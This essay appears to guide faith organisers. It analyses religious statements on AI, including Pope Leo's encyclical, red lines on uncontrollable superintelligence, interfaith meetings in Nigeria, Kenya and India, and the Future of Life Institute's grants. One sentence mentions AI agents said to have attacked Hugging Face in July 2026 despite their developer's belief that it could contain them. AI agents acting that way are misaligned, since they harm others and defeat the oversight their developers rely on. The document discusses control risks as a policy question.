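Church bodies quickly began helping people study the text. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Magnifica humanitas* shares a video and infographics from the Holy See. The Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* directs readers to a study kit from the human development dicastery and highlights Leo's appeal to "remain human". By September the American bishops had their task force. These efforts show that Catholic institutions took the encyclical seriously, but not that parishioners read it or agreed with it.

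Sally Scholz, writing in the National Catholic Reporter, praised Leo's emphasis on solidarity and said the encyclical "beautifully synthesizes the tradition". Other Catholics thought Leo was too gentle. Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer and critic of AI, called the text "disappointingly measured and cautious" in the New York Times.

Walther has a point, since a company can praise human dignity without changing anything it does. Leo's defenders can reply that a pope writes for countries with very different laws, and that a detailed demand could be out of date within months. *Rerum Novarum* also left the details to others. This reply works only if other people do supply the details, so the best answer to Walther would be a demand from bishops or lay Catholics that is specific enough for a company to fail to meet it.

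In First Things, Ned Desmond called the encyclical a missed opportunity and the comparison with Nehemiah a "blind spot". The biblical story does fit awkwardly with parts of Leo's message, since Nehemiah's builders carried weapons while they worked and he told hostile neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem. A Catholic could answer that Leo needs only part of the story. The Book of Nehemiah lists the families and trades that each repaired a stretch of the wall, a good picture of shared responsibility. An organiser who uses the image with people of several faiths should make clear that she means the shared repairs and not the exclusion of outsiders.

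In *Providence*, Luma Simms instead criticised Leo for not citing *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI's 1968 encyclical against artificial contraception, and speculated that the older encyclical might lose relevance in Catholic social thought. The omission matters to some Catholics because Paul VI also argued that people's power over their own bodies should have limits. But Leo's argument about AI doesn't depend on the teaching on contraception, and leaving that teaching out makes it easier to cooperate with Protestants, Jews and others who reject it. An organiser should still know that some Catholics see AI and contraception as a single subject.

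Communities outside the Church may value Leo's arguments without wanting a document like his. David Zvi Kalman, for example, prefers Judaism's decentralisation. At the launch, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah praised the Vatican's role as "informed critics", but he was an invited speaker, so his praise is weak evidence of how the industry as a whole felt.

Other readers took the encyclical as an attack on particular people in technology. John Grosso, of the Catholic website Where Peter Is, saw the Tolkien quotation as a criticism of Peter Thiel, an investor and admirer of Tolkien whose politics Grosso considers authoritarian. People joked online about the "Butlerian jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. A visitor who has seen these jokes may expect Catholics to be much more hostile to AI than Leo is.

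After the detection program Pangram flagged several paragraphs of the encyclical, some critics asked whether AI had helped to write it. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic doubted the program's reliability and pointed to a report that Leo had written with pen and paper. Detection programs do make mistakes, so the result proves little. Popes have long used human drafters, and an encyclical has authority because the pope approves and signs it. Proof that a chatbot had written parts of it would still embarrass a pope who tells people not to give up their own judgement.

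Leo himself raised a more serious question about the Church's moral standing when he apologised in the encyclical for its role in slavery. He acknowledged in the notes that political and economic needs at times "overcame the demands of the Gospel". A sceptic could say that an institution with this record should not lecture technology companies. One could also say that people who have seen their own institution put money and power before morality know what to look for in others.

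### Openings for joint work

The encyclical gives an organiser several places to begin. Drawing on Leo's concern for work, a diocese could join trade unions in asking employers for notice and retraining before they automate jobs. Catholic schools could act on his teaching on truth by sharing lessons on deepfakes with other schools. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, whatever they think about God or just war, already share his view that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill.

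Ruth and Daniel would find much of their own thinking in the text. Ruth could use its teaching on shared goods to press for fair prices, and Daniel could use its account of human greatness to explain why children should not hand their parents over to machines. Esther could support most of Leo's requests without believing that AGI is near, because the problems of work, deepfakes and weapons don't depend on AGI.

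A few common approaches would go badly with Catholic audiences. "AI is just a tool" contradicts Leo's view that technology is never neutral. Arguing that a country must build the most powerful system before its rival does would conflict with his opposition to an arms race. A speaker who calls AI humanity's natural successor would be rejecting Leo's account of dignity, and one who defends people's worth by listing things that machines still can't do would be undermining it. An engineer who offers to let a system make moral decisions because it is more consistent than people would be asking Catholics to give up the human responsibility that Leo defends.

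A better first meeting might begin with one paragraph of the encyclical and one local decision. For example, an organiser could read paragraph 99 with the managers of a Catholic hospital and ask who would answer to a patient's family if the hospital's diagnostic software made a fatal mistake. If nobody can name that person, the group could work on that question together.

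## Agreeing on a request: principles, red lines and laws

A community that knows what worries it about AI still has to decide what to ask for. It can ask for a broad principle, such as respect for human dignity, or for a particular law. It can also propose a red line, a limit on building or using AI that the community believes must never be crossed.

Several Catholic bishops wrote to Congress in June 2025 asking for human oversight of employment decisions, according to Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). This request could be expressed as a principle, a red line or a law. The principle is that people should remain responsible for deciding who gets a job. A red line might be that no employer may let software reject an applicant without a person's agreement. A law would also have to specify which employers it covers, what a manager must be able to see and change,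 who inspects the system, and what happens to employers who break the rules. This detail matters because, as Blaze Media argues, putting a manager's name on a decision doesn't make the process accountable if the manager can't explain why the software rejected a qualified applicant.

### What each kind of request costs

Almost anyone can sign a principle, including the companies whose conduct worries the people who wrote it. A firm that sells hiring software and a union that wants to ban it could both endorse human dignity. But a principle lasts, because it can apply to products that nobody had imagined when it was signed.

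A red line is clearer than a principle, but fewer people will sign it. An employer with 10,000 applicants for one job might refuse to sign the red line on hiring. Those who do sign can point to a company that has crossed it, but they can't stop the company unless it or a government adopts the limit.

A law is binding, but few clergy know enough about legislation to draft one, and believers who agree about dignity may disagree about fines or federal power. Funding can also give a group a reason to write red lines even if a law would serve its members better. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants. Applicants had to identify red lines of their own choosing and could not spend the money on lobbying.

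A coalition can make a specific request without losing signatories. In June 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) joined other faith leaders in asking Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. A Baptist who wanted strict rules for chatbots and a Catholic who cared mainly about jobs could both support this, because each state would remain free to choose its own rules. Anyone could also see whether Congress complied, and the Senate rejected the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation by 99 votes to 1. But the NAE soon warned that the House might put a similar measure into a defence bill, so the request had to be made again.

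Some Christians doubt that laws can do much about AI. Blaze Media's *It's a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement* predicts that attempts to stop a godlike machine through legislation will fail. It quotes St Paul's words that "the letter kills, but the Spirit gives life", while accepting that his point is spiritual. A Christian can agree that laws don't save souls and still support laws that keep people safe, such as those requiring brake inspections on school buses.

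### The main documents compared

Most of the best-known religious texts on AI combine principles with a few firmer demands.

| Document and date | Who signed or adopted it | What it asks for | Whom it asks | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Statement of Principles, April 2019 | About 65 evangelical leaders at first | Human responsibility for moral decisions, and no coercive use of data | Mainly churches, but also companies and governments | Rarely, because most of it states beliefs |
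| Rome Call for AI Ethics, February 2020 | A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and the Italian government, with religious leaders joining later | Transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy | Its signatories and others who build or use AI | In part, but it has no inspector |
| Southern Baptist resolution, June 2023 | Messengers at the annual meeting | "The utmost care and discernment" | Civic, industry and government leaders | No |
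| Letter to President Trump, May 2025 | Two evangelical leaders, later joined by others | An advisory council, or a similar role for an existing body, with people of faith involved | The president | Yes for the council, but hardly for the rest |
| Catholic bishops' letter, June 2025 | Several bishops who chair committees | A regulatory framework, including human oversight of hiring and weapons | Congress | In part, because "oversight" needs a definition |
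| Fraternity appeal, September 2025 | Scientists and other thinkers who met in Rome | Several red lines, including no life-and-death decisions by AI | Pope Leo and world leaders | Yes for some of the red lines |
| Joint Statement on AI Ethics, October 2025, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Christian and Jewish leaders at first | Five principles, independent evaluation, and no superintelligence until people agree to it | Companies, governments and believers | Yes for evaluation, but nobody has the job of judging agreement |
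| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, including Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Vatican on AI | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody in particular | Only if someone defines superintelligence and consensus |

The NAE issued its own policy statement on AI in October 2026. Mint's *AI has a god problem* mentions the statement but doesn't describe its terms. Anyone who plans to approach the NAE should start with that statement.

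Other bodies have yet to agree on anything about AI. The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 American denominations, approved four statements in October 2026, none of them on AI. One was very specific, opposing a plan to livestream an execution at Fort Hood. According to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), members discussed AI at a breakfast meeting and plan a longer gathering early in 2027 to decide how to provide guidance. An organiser has a better chance of influencing that guidance before the council votes on it.

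### The Rome Call and the Joint Statement

The Rome Call and the Joint Statement are easy to confuse because both come from Rome and concern AI ethics. In its report on the October 2025 summit, the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) said that participants had signed the Rome Call. But the five principles it listed are those of the Joint Statement: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Walter Kim, the NAE's president, has since confirmed that he and others signed "a Joint Statement on AI Ethics" at a meeting convened by the American Security Foundation.

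The Rome Call is more than five years older. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM signed it in February 2020, so it includes promises from companies about their own conduct. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, and leaders from several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Joint Statement quotes the Rome Call as an earlier text, which may have added to the confusion.

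The mistake matters because the Joint Statement, unlike the Rome Call, sets a limit on superintelligence. Its signatories included Kim, fellow evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Gabriel Salguero, and Rabbi David Bashevkin. Christian Daily quotes their "collective moral red line" that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public. An organiser who tells an evangelical pastor only that Kim signed the Rome Call leaves out this limit, which is the part most relevant to loss of control.

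This limit is closer to a conditional pause than to a red line, because the signatories' objection would lapse if scientists became confident and the public approved. Someone who thinks that making a mind greater than ours is sinful would find this too weak, since public approval can't make a sin acceptable. The condition also doesn't specify who has to agree. A poll of Americans, a treaty between governments and a vote at the United Nations could produce different answers.

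Other parts of the Joint Statement are easier to test. The signatories want AI systems to cite their sources and state their limitations, which a volunteer could check by asking a chatbot 50 questions. They also want independent evaluation of AI systems, and anyone can ask a company who evaluated its systems.

Many of the signatories met again in Athens in late May 2026 and invited other faith leaders to join them. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, they reaffirmed the statement and launched an initiative called Moral Compass, which will bring religious and technical people together, train leaders, and develop tools to measure how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints reports that its apostle Gerrit Gong had called for a similar evaluation at a Vatican City summit in October 2025. Such tools could make the principles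 easier to enforce, but their designers will have to decide whose values count. Christians and Jews would disagree about how a chatbot should best answer a question about the Messiah, but they could probably agree that it should describe each faith in terms its members would recognise.

### The formula in the letter to President Trump

The letter to President Trump contains the most useful short formula in these documents. Its signatories support rapid development of "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases and solve practical problems" but reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025).

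Ruth, Daniel and Esther could all sign those two clauses. Ruth wants the dementia cure but doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves, so she would be glad to rule out machines they can't control. Daniel doesn't object to medicine and would rather have tools than replacements for people. Esther doubts that anyone will build a smarter-than-human machine soon, so she loses nothing by rejecting one. Even Joseph Hutchinson, the Orangeburg pastor who hopes for cures and opposes a slowdown, might sign, because the formula allows rapid progress on everything else.

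Their agreement would be real but narrow. The formula doesn't cover the price of the cure, so Ruth would still need a separate promise about it. It also permits the robotic care homes that Daniel dislikes, as long as somebody can control the robots. And nobody could cite Esther's signature as evidence that she expects superintelligence.

The signatories also left their main terms undefined. Chess programs have played better than people for decades, so "smarter-than-human" needs a list of tasks or a phrase such as "at nearly all intellectual work". "Autonomous" might mean acting for an hour without instructions, or choosing its own goals. The makers of a drug-discovery system that plans and runs its own experiments could call it a tool, while critics call it an autonomous machine.

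The hardest phrase to apply is "nobody knows how to control". A company could say that it does know how, and the letter names nobody to test the claim. OpenAI presumably thought it could contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A stronger version would require developers to satisfy an independent evaluator that they can control a system before they train or release it.

The phrase can also be read in two ways. Some signatories may think all smarter-than-human machines would be uncontrollable, so the phrase rules them all out. Others may read it as ruling out only the uncontrollable ones and allowing a superintelligence that obeys its owner. Both groups can sign today, but they would disagree about what it rules out as soon as a developer announced that it had solved the problem of control.

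The rest of the letter makes this tension worse. The signatories told Trump that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down and that America must win the AI race, but not at any cost. They didn't say what the United States should do if a rival were about to build an uncontrollable machine first, which is when those last two aims would conflict. Their request was much milder than the formula. They suggested creating an advisory council or giving a similar job to an existing body, which Trump could have done without preventing anyone from building anything.

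### Wording that nobody can break

A simple way to test a request is to try to describe something a company might do next month that would clearly violate it. "AI must serve the common good" fails because a company can claim that almost any product does. The Southern Baptists' call for care and discernment also fails, because any developer can claim to exercise both.

The 2019 evangelical statement does better in places. It has 12 articles, each affirming some things and denying others. One denies that consent, even informed consent, is the only ethical standard for collecting personal data, so a company could not defend itself merely by showing that users had ticked a box. The statement also warns against using AI to "suppress free expression or other basic human rights" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019), which a government would plainly be doing if it used AI to track down peaceful critics.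 But David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today (*The Gospel of AI*, 2019) that the statement was strong in theology and "less strong on the practical issues". Tripp Parker, who worked on machine learning at Amazon and reviewed the text before publication, wanted more about how sin affects the people who develop AI and a more positive vision of what AI could do.

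Weak verbs such as "encourage" are another problem. *Asian bishops urge safeguards on artificial intelligence use* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Macau in October 2026, the communications office of the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences promised to encourage national bishops' conferences to set safeguards for the use of AI. The office could keep that promise by sending a letter. The federation cannot command national conferences, so "encourage" accurately describes what it can do, but it could still have set a date by which it would report which conferences had acted.

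A promise about one's own conduct is often easier to check. In November 2026 the American Catholic bishops decided that their conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", as the Associated Press reported. Unlike a letter to Congress, this rule binds the people who wrote it. Outsiders could check whether the conference's investments follow the rule, but they would need to know what counts as failing to safeguard dignity. The bishops could name a few disqualifying products, such as weapons that choose their own human targets or chatbots that have sexual conversations with children.

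Broad wording is still useful for starting a discussion. The USCCB, the bishops' conference, also published a list of ten steps with headings such as "Promote the Dignity of Work". The list would suit a parish noticeboard, but it would be much less useful to a member of Congress deciding how to vote.

### Leaders who sign without their members

The Joint Statement puts the number of people of faith at more than six billion, a figure Kim repeated in his newspaper article. That many people might care about the subject, but nobody asked them about superintelligence. A politician who notices this may discount the whole statement.

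Counting signatures can also mislead. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, attributed the 2025 letter to two evangelical leaders, Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. The Christian Post counted about a dozen prominent supporters. A later copy carries 32 names, because the web page invites other leaders to sign through a form. The letter opens in the name of "Christian leaders of the USA", but the list includes a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". Their support may be sincere, but it doesn't make the letter more representative of American churches.

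The most influential signatory may be Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter gives his title, but it is unclear whether he signed for himself or for his church. An organiser could avoid this ambiguity by asking each signatory to choose either "in a personal capacity" or "on behalf of", and to name the board or meeting that gave permission.

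The Southern Baptists have produced AI texts with three different kinds of backing. The denomination's public policy agency released the 2019 statement, and J. D. Greear, then the Convention's president, signed it. Messengers at the annual meeting first voted on an AI resolution in 2023, the only one of the three texts put to a vote there. In June 2026 representatives of the Convention's agencies and institutions helped write Lifeway's *The Brentwood Statement* (2026) to guide ministers and start conversations in churches.

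Swiss churches took more time to consult. In October 2026 Catholic, Protestant and evangelical bodies jointly published guidelines on AI. According to The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders' AI guidelines*, a working group drawn from several churches revised the text and incorporated more than 200 comments from a wider consultation. This gave people a chance to object before publication, though it doesn't prove that ordinary churchgoers agree with the result. The drafters also used AI for research, editing and translation. The bishops' conference explained this after The Pillar's detection tools flagged the text. A note in the guidelines would have made that explanation unnecessary.

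Consultation takes months, but a bill may come to a vote within days. A community can prepare by asking members which limits they support and authorising a small committee to apply them. The committee could then sign an urgent letter about children and chatbots, for example, but would have to consult members before supporting a ban on superintelligence.

### Politics that narrows the support

Many people who accept the formula in the letter to Trump could not have signed the letter. It addressed him as "the AI President", attributed his power to "Divine Providence" and ended with a hope to "make America great". A Democrat, a Canadian bishop or a rabbi wary of divine claims about politicians might refuse to sign it even if they agreed about uncontrollable machines.

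There is a case for writing this way. The letter was addressed to Trump, who was more likely to read it if it came from friends who praised him. Evangelicals who support him may also trust a warning about AI more when it comes with his politics than when it comes from an academic. But this approach ties the text to him. When Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax in September 2026, anyone still using the letter had to explain why it had described him as the leader chosen to guide the technology.

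The authors also overgeneralised about other religions when they claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where people no longer need to work. The Hindu writer Katir, for example, looks forward to such a world because it would leave more time for meditation. Readers who know this may doubt the authors' other claims.

Progressive drafters can make the same mistake. A coalition that adds climate policy or voting rights to a request about AI will lose conservatives who would have supported the part about AI. An organiser could put the shared request on one page and let each community write its own covering letter, with its own theology and any praise or criticism of politicians. A Baptist could then quote Genesis and a Buddhist could write about attention without either having to endorse the other's reasons.

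Removing theology altogether also weakens a request's appeal to believers. Some critics asked why the 2019 evangelical statement contained articles on sexuality or the image of God. Leaving out the image of God would have made the statement easier for secular people to sign, but it would have given evangelicals less reason to read it. The covering letter lets a community keep the beliefs that make the request matter to its members.

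### The Southern Baptists' own review

Few religious groups have published an assessment of their own AI statement. One exception is ERLC's *Nine months later*, a review by one of the people who led work on the 2019 evangelical statement. He aimed to be faithful to Christian teaching and to encourage serious discussion with people outside the church.

He reported more than 80 mentions in major media outlets and said the statement had become one of the agency's most popular pieces of content that year. He also said professors at religious and secular universities had assigned it to students. Employees at large technology companies had told him it led their teams to think critically about how they designed and released their products.

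He also answered critics. Most complaints were about subjects the authors had left out to keep the document short. Other critics said that it was not ecumenical enough, meaning that it drew on too narrow a range of Christian traditions. He replied that this was deliberate because the authors wanted to add an evangelical perspective to the discussion. They had also included subjects that were not yet pressing, such as AGI, so that the text would last.

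That last decision looks wise now. The denial that people may hand their moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created" still applies, while a statement limited to the products of 2019 would be of little use in a discussion of superintelligence.

The evidence of success is weaker. The reviewer was assessing his own project, and media coverage shows only that journalists noticed the statement. He gave no number for the professors or employees, named no product that a company had changed, and didn't report what ordinary congregants thought. It would be unfair to call the statement a failure for not producing new laws, since he had promised only discussion. But a group that wants to change what a company or government does would need to write down, before publishing, which decision it hopes to affect and when it will check for an effect.

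### Drafting a request that people can sign

A community can start from another community's AI policy. Marian Edmonds-Allen, one of the faith leaders who spoke to Deseret News (2026), advised congregations and denominations that need help with a policy to consult those that already have one. Leaders of other churches admired the Latter-day Saints' principles and policies but saw obstacles to copying them. One likely obstacle is that a policy written for a church with central leadership would need changes where every congregation governs itself.

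Suppose the county where Ruth, Daniel and Esther live plans to buy an AI system for its care homes. Their congregation could begin with the principle that old people deserve human care, then work out what the county would have to do differently. Daniel might ask that a member of staff still sit with every resident each day. Ruth might want the county to publish the system's price and every serious error the system makes. Esther could support both requests without accepting any forecast, because they would apply only to a system the county had bought.

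If some members also want to oppose superintelligence, they could do so in a separate letter to Congress. A member who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could then sign only the letter to the county. The organiser should report the number of signatures on each letter, along with the size of the congregation.

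## Bringing leaders together across faiths and countries

A single congregation has little influence over a national AI strategy, so religious leaders who want a say in national policy often meet leaders of other churches or faiths first. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has supported many of these meetings. FLI already holds a firm position that people should build AI as a tool and that nobody should build systems people can't control.

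William Jones leads FLI's work with religions, which includes publishing essays, holding events and awarding grants. In July 2024 the programme ran workshops in Cambridge and Washington, mostly for academics and technologists. Later events in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Utah involved people with much more standing in their own communities.

### Planning the meeting

A body that the guests already trust should send the invitation, because it will still be there after the foreign visitors leave. A foreign nonprofit can offer money and experts, but it lacks the standing to ask a bishop to do anything afterwards.

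The organiser can then compare the guest list with the people AI will affect. Most of the speakers at a Nigerian press event in May 2026 were senior clergymen, who worried about children, culture and faith in God. *Religious coalition on AI sets AGI agenda for FG* (Oboh, 2026) reports that Nneoma Mary Onyemara, a Methodist women's leader, said young women no longer take advice from older ones. None of the clergymen mentioned this problem, so a meeting of senior clergymen alone would have missed it.

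Technical experts also bring their own priorities. At a meeting in Abuja, the AI safety engineer Faruna Godwin warned that AI systems that support few local languages could lead to "digital colonisation", as Auta reported in *Religious leaders seek inclusion in Nigeria’s AI policy, demand ethical safeguards*. A visiting expert on superintelligence might not have thought of this. Inviting two experts who disagree, at least one of them local, is safer.

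Organisers also need to decide in advance whether they want to learn what the guests think or win their support. FLI wanted support at a January 2026 conference in New Orleans, which wasn't only for religious leaders. Richardson writes in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre of FLI opened the conference by calling the race to replace human beings immoral, and that he wanted a declaration by the end. A guest who disagreed would have had to contradict the host, with little time to persuade anyone else. Organisers who want to learn should hear from the guests before the experts speak, and those who want signatures should send out the draft with the invitation.

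Before the guests leave, each task should have a person who has agreed to do it by a set date, and the organiser should know who will pay for it.

### Abuja, November 2024

The Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, brought leaders together in Abuja from 19 to 21 November 2024. The Christian council's Institute of Church and Society organised the meeting with FLI's support.

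The leaders worried that their communities knew too little about AI and had too little say in policy. In their communiqué they called AI "value-neutral", which is close to the view that Pope Leo later rejected. They recommended training, work with the government on regulation, and resources for schools, including materials for computerised exams. The Nigerian Tribune's account of the communiqué contains no demand about AGI.

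The two bodies later formed the Nigeria Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence. At a press conference in Kaduna in April 2025, the coalition called for a ban on "uncontrollable Artificial General Intelligence" that would disempower workers, undermine relationships or reduce human agency. It also wanted Nigerians to use AI in farming, health and education, and warned against making AI an idol, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria*.

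The coalition later ran a workshop for journalists in Lagos and held a symposium in March 2026, where the Christian council's general secretary, Evans Onyemara, said Nigerians could demand AI laws and help create AI that met their own needs, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*.

But by May 2026, 18 months after the Abuja meeting, the leaders were still asking for a place in policymaking. Nigeria's 2024 AI strategy provides for an ethics expert group drawn from academia, industry, government and civil society. Kolade Fadahunsi, who directs the Institute of Church and Society, complained that this list leaves out religious leaders. Religious leaders could count as civil society, but the coalition would have to persuade officials of this. It would be easy to check whether the leaders had been given a place.

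### Nairobi, July 2025

The All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC), whose members include Protestant, Anglican, Orthodox and African Indigenous churches, held a meeting with FLI for 25 church leaders in Nairobi on 8 and 9 July 2025. The AACC's president, Lydia Neshangwe, urged the leaders to draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that people are human through their relationships with others. William Jones described AI's benefits for health care and education, then warned that AGI could concentrate power and reduce human agency, according to the AACC's *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation*.

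Another speaker, Humphrey Muchuma, who founded the organisation INUA-AI, said that AI could wipe out cultural and religious identity and deepen poverty by destroying jobs. Lesmore Gibson Ezekiel, the AACC's director of programmes, was sad that many young people relied on AI for emotional therapy. The AACC had a chance to ask young people about this less than four months later, when it brought 496 youth leaders to Nairobi.

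The church leaders agreed to set up a permanent working group on AI and faith, according to the World Council of Churches' *African church leaders explore artificial intelligence* (2025). They also planned training, teaching in seminaries, policy briefs for governments and the African Union, and an African ethical framework for AI. These plans were more definite than those from Abuja, and churches could carry out most of them without waiting for a government.

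How much has followed is less clear. *The African Pulse* (All Africa Conference of Churches, 2026) reports that the AACC told its partners about its continuing work on AI in June 2026. The AACC was therefore still discussing AI after the meeting, but this doesn't show that the working group has met. The *2025 Annual Report* (All Africa Conference of Churches, 2026) lists eleven programme areas, and AI is not one of them. With 34 mission and programme staff for the whole continent, the AACC may struggle to add another.

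### Haridwar and Salt Lake City, autumn 2025

The Haridwar meeting included senior officials, whom the Nigerians had lacked. Chinmay Pandya of the All World Gayatri Parivar hosted it with FLI on 16 September 2025, at a university in the city, as a preliminary event for India's AI Impact Summit. The guests included the speaker of the lower house of parliament, the chief minister and governor of the state, and the head of IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, also attended.

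FLI says the participants discussed how AI and Indian faith traditions affect each other, but it doesn't report their specific concerns or any decision. Pandya himself fears that AI will take away people's purpose and agency, and he may have wanted officials to hear this. The government's later summit ended with a declaration that included "secure and trusted AI", but no evidence links that wording to the event in Haridwar. The most likely follow-up is an Indian project, listed among FLI's grants, that aims to set moral boundaries for AI and produce a consensus statement reflecting Hinduism and Indian spirituality.

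Latter-day Saints met in Salt Lake City on 3 and 4 November 2025, in their church's office building. Organized Intelligence, an FLI-supported initiative led by Medlir Mema and the organisation Faith Matters, convened the meeting. The participants, who included artists and technologists, looked for a response to AI grounded in Latter-day Saint theology. The apostle Gerrit Gong attended, which showed that senior leaders were interested but didn't make the participants' conclusions church policy.

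FLI reports no joint statement from Salt Lake City either, but the follow-up is clearer. FLI has since awarded a grant to fund a conference hosted by Organized Intelligence, work towards a "Magna Carta of AI", and a new Multifaith AI Council in Utah.

### Berlin, April 2026

The AACC also took part in a symposium that FLI did not help organise. The World Association for Christian Communication held it in Berlin on 13 and 14 April 2026 with the World Council of Churches and two German Protestant organisations. Its theme was digital rights and AI accountability, according to the World Council of Churches' *International symposium to lay path towards digital justice in times of AI* (2026). The guests included faith leaders, communication experts and digital rights advocates. The All Africa Conference of Churches reported on the meeting under the headline *Faith Leaders Call for Ethical Use and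 Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

The AACC heard a warning about AGI at a meeting with FLI, and discussed digital rights at a meeting organised by a communication association. Each organiser chose a subject it already worked on. FLI is not unusual in this, but a body that accepts only one sponsor's invitations will get a narrow view of AI.

The contrast is imperfect because one of the Berlin organisers had also worked with FLI. In February 2026 the World Council of Churches held an online panel on the risks of AGI, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was one of the speakers, according to the council's *Panel discussion will focus on risks of AI* (2026).

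### Where FLI's grants went

FLI offered religious projects between $30,000 and $300,000 each, up to $1.5 million in total. Its archive lists 16 projects.

| Tradition | Number | Grantees and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 4 | The Gospel Coalition (podcast and training); Wheaton College (a curriculum for pastors on social AI); small groups in American churches; moral guidance for the worldwide evangelical movement |
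| Catholic | 2 | New Polity, a media organisation (an event in Washington); a project for Catholic leaders in Europe |
| Orthodox | 2 | Scholars from five Orthodox churches; a project on AI in Orthodox theology |
| Other Christian | 3 | Organized Intelligence (Latter-day Saint); media and online sessions for Presbyterians and others; a network of around 350 churches |
| Muslim | 2 | Ethical guidance in Pakistan; a declaration by scholars from the Middle East and North Africa |
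| Christian and Muslim | 1 | The African Faith & AI Initiative |
| Hindu | 1 | The Indian consensus statement |
| Jewish | 1 | Education for Reform rabbis |

The network is probably the World Council of Churches, which has 356 member churches. Eleven of the 16 projects are Christian and none is Buddhist, although FLI has published an essay by the Buddhist philosopher Peter Hershock.

If FLI kept to its limit of $1.5 million, the average grant is less than $94,000. Projects may last three years, but FLI initially funds only the first year and decides later whether to fund more. It gave priority to projects that could show an impact within a year, which suits conferences better than the slower work of persuading a denomination.

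### Does the funder shape the conclusions?

Critics can object that groups funded by an organisation with a firm position on AGI will tend to adopt that position. Besides requiring red lines, FLI referred applicants to its own position on AI so that they could "assess alignment". Its two examples of acceptable red lines came from the evangelical letter to President Trump and the Fraternity appeal to Pope Leo. FLI had links to both through Tegmark, who was speaking at the conference where the letter was launched and belonged to the working group that produced the appeal.

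Nigeria offers the best evidence of influence. The leaders who had called AI value-neutral in November 2024 belonged, five months later, to a coalition that wanted to prohibit uncontrollable AGI. This is very close to FLI's position, and the News Agency of Nigeria (2025) listed FLI as a member of the coalition. A Nigerian official could reasonably ask whether the demand came from the mosques and churches or from their American partner. But the leaders may have learned more about AGI from experts and found the arguments convincing, and there would be nothing improper about that.

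FLI's language has spread too. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, calls religions "resilient institutions that have for so long cultivated wisdom", a phrase that also appears on FLI's project page. Readers could easily mistake one organisation's phrase for something that several faiths had arrived at separately.

FLI replies that each group decides its own red lines, and there is some evidence for this. At the FLI-supported event in Lagos in May 2026, Archbishop Adegbemi Adewale spoke of AGI's "existential threat". Akaninyene Obot, the Christian council's treasurer, said people have a right to pursue AGI as an economic activity, so long as they leave culture and religion alone. FLI has also published Kalman's case for machine personhood and Chaudhary's criticism of discussions about positive AI futures.

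So FLI evidently doesn't tell its partners what to say, but its reply doesn't address how it chooses them. A group may draw its own red lines, but it has to have some, and one that welcomed AGI would have little reason to apply. Grantees who hope for a second year of funding also have a reason not to disappoint FLI. As a result, religious groups will most likely talk about AGI more than they otherwise would, while still giving their own reasons for their conclusions.

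A group that takes FLI's money can reduce this risk by disclosing the grant on every statement, inviting an expert who disagrees with FLI, and writing its first draft without FLI's staff. The sponsor should not be a member of a coalition that claims to speak for believers.

### One faith or several

When leaders of one faith meet on their own, they can reason from beliefs they share. The Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City could discuss what AI means for personal revelation without first defending revelation to outsiders. A single-faith meeting is also the better choice when a community needs authoritative guidance, because a rabbi can't settle a question of Catholic teaching.

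A request to a government works better when it comes from a meeting of several faiths, especially in a divided country. If Nigerian Christians alone demanded seats on an ethics panel, they might appear to be seeking an advantage over Muslims. The coalition avoids this by asking for seats for both. It still leaves out followers of traditional African religions, and the Christian Council of Nigeria doesn't include Catholics. Onyemara has suggested taking the matter to the Christian Association of Nigeria, which does.

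Andrea Ciucci, a priest who promotes the Rome Call for AI Ethics, advises multi-faith meetings to focus on action. If different religions discuss theology, he said, "we will never get out of it alive" (Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*). His advice suited the signing of the Rome Call in Hiroshima, which brought together representatives of 11 religions.

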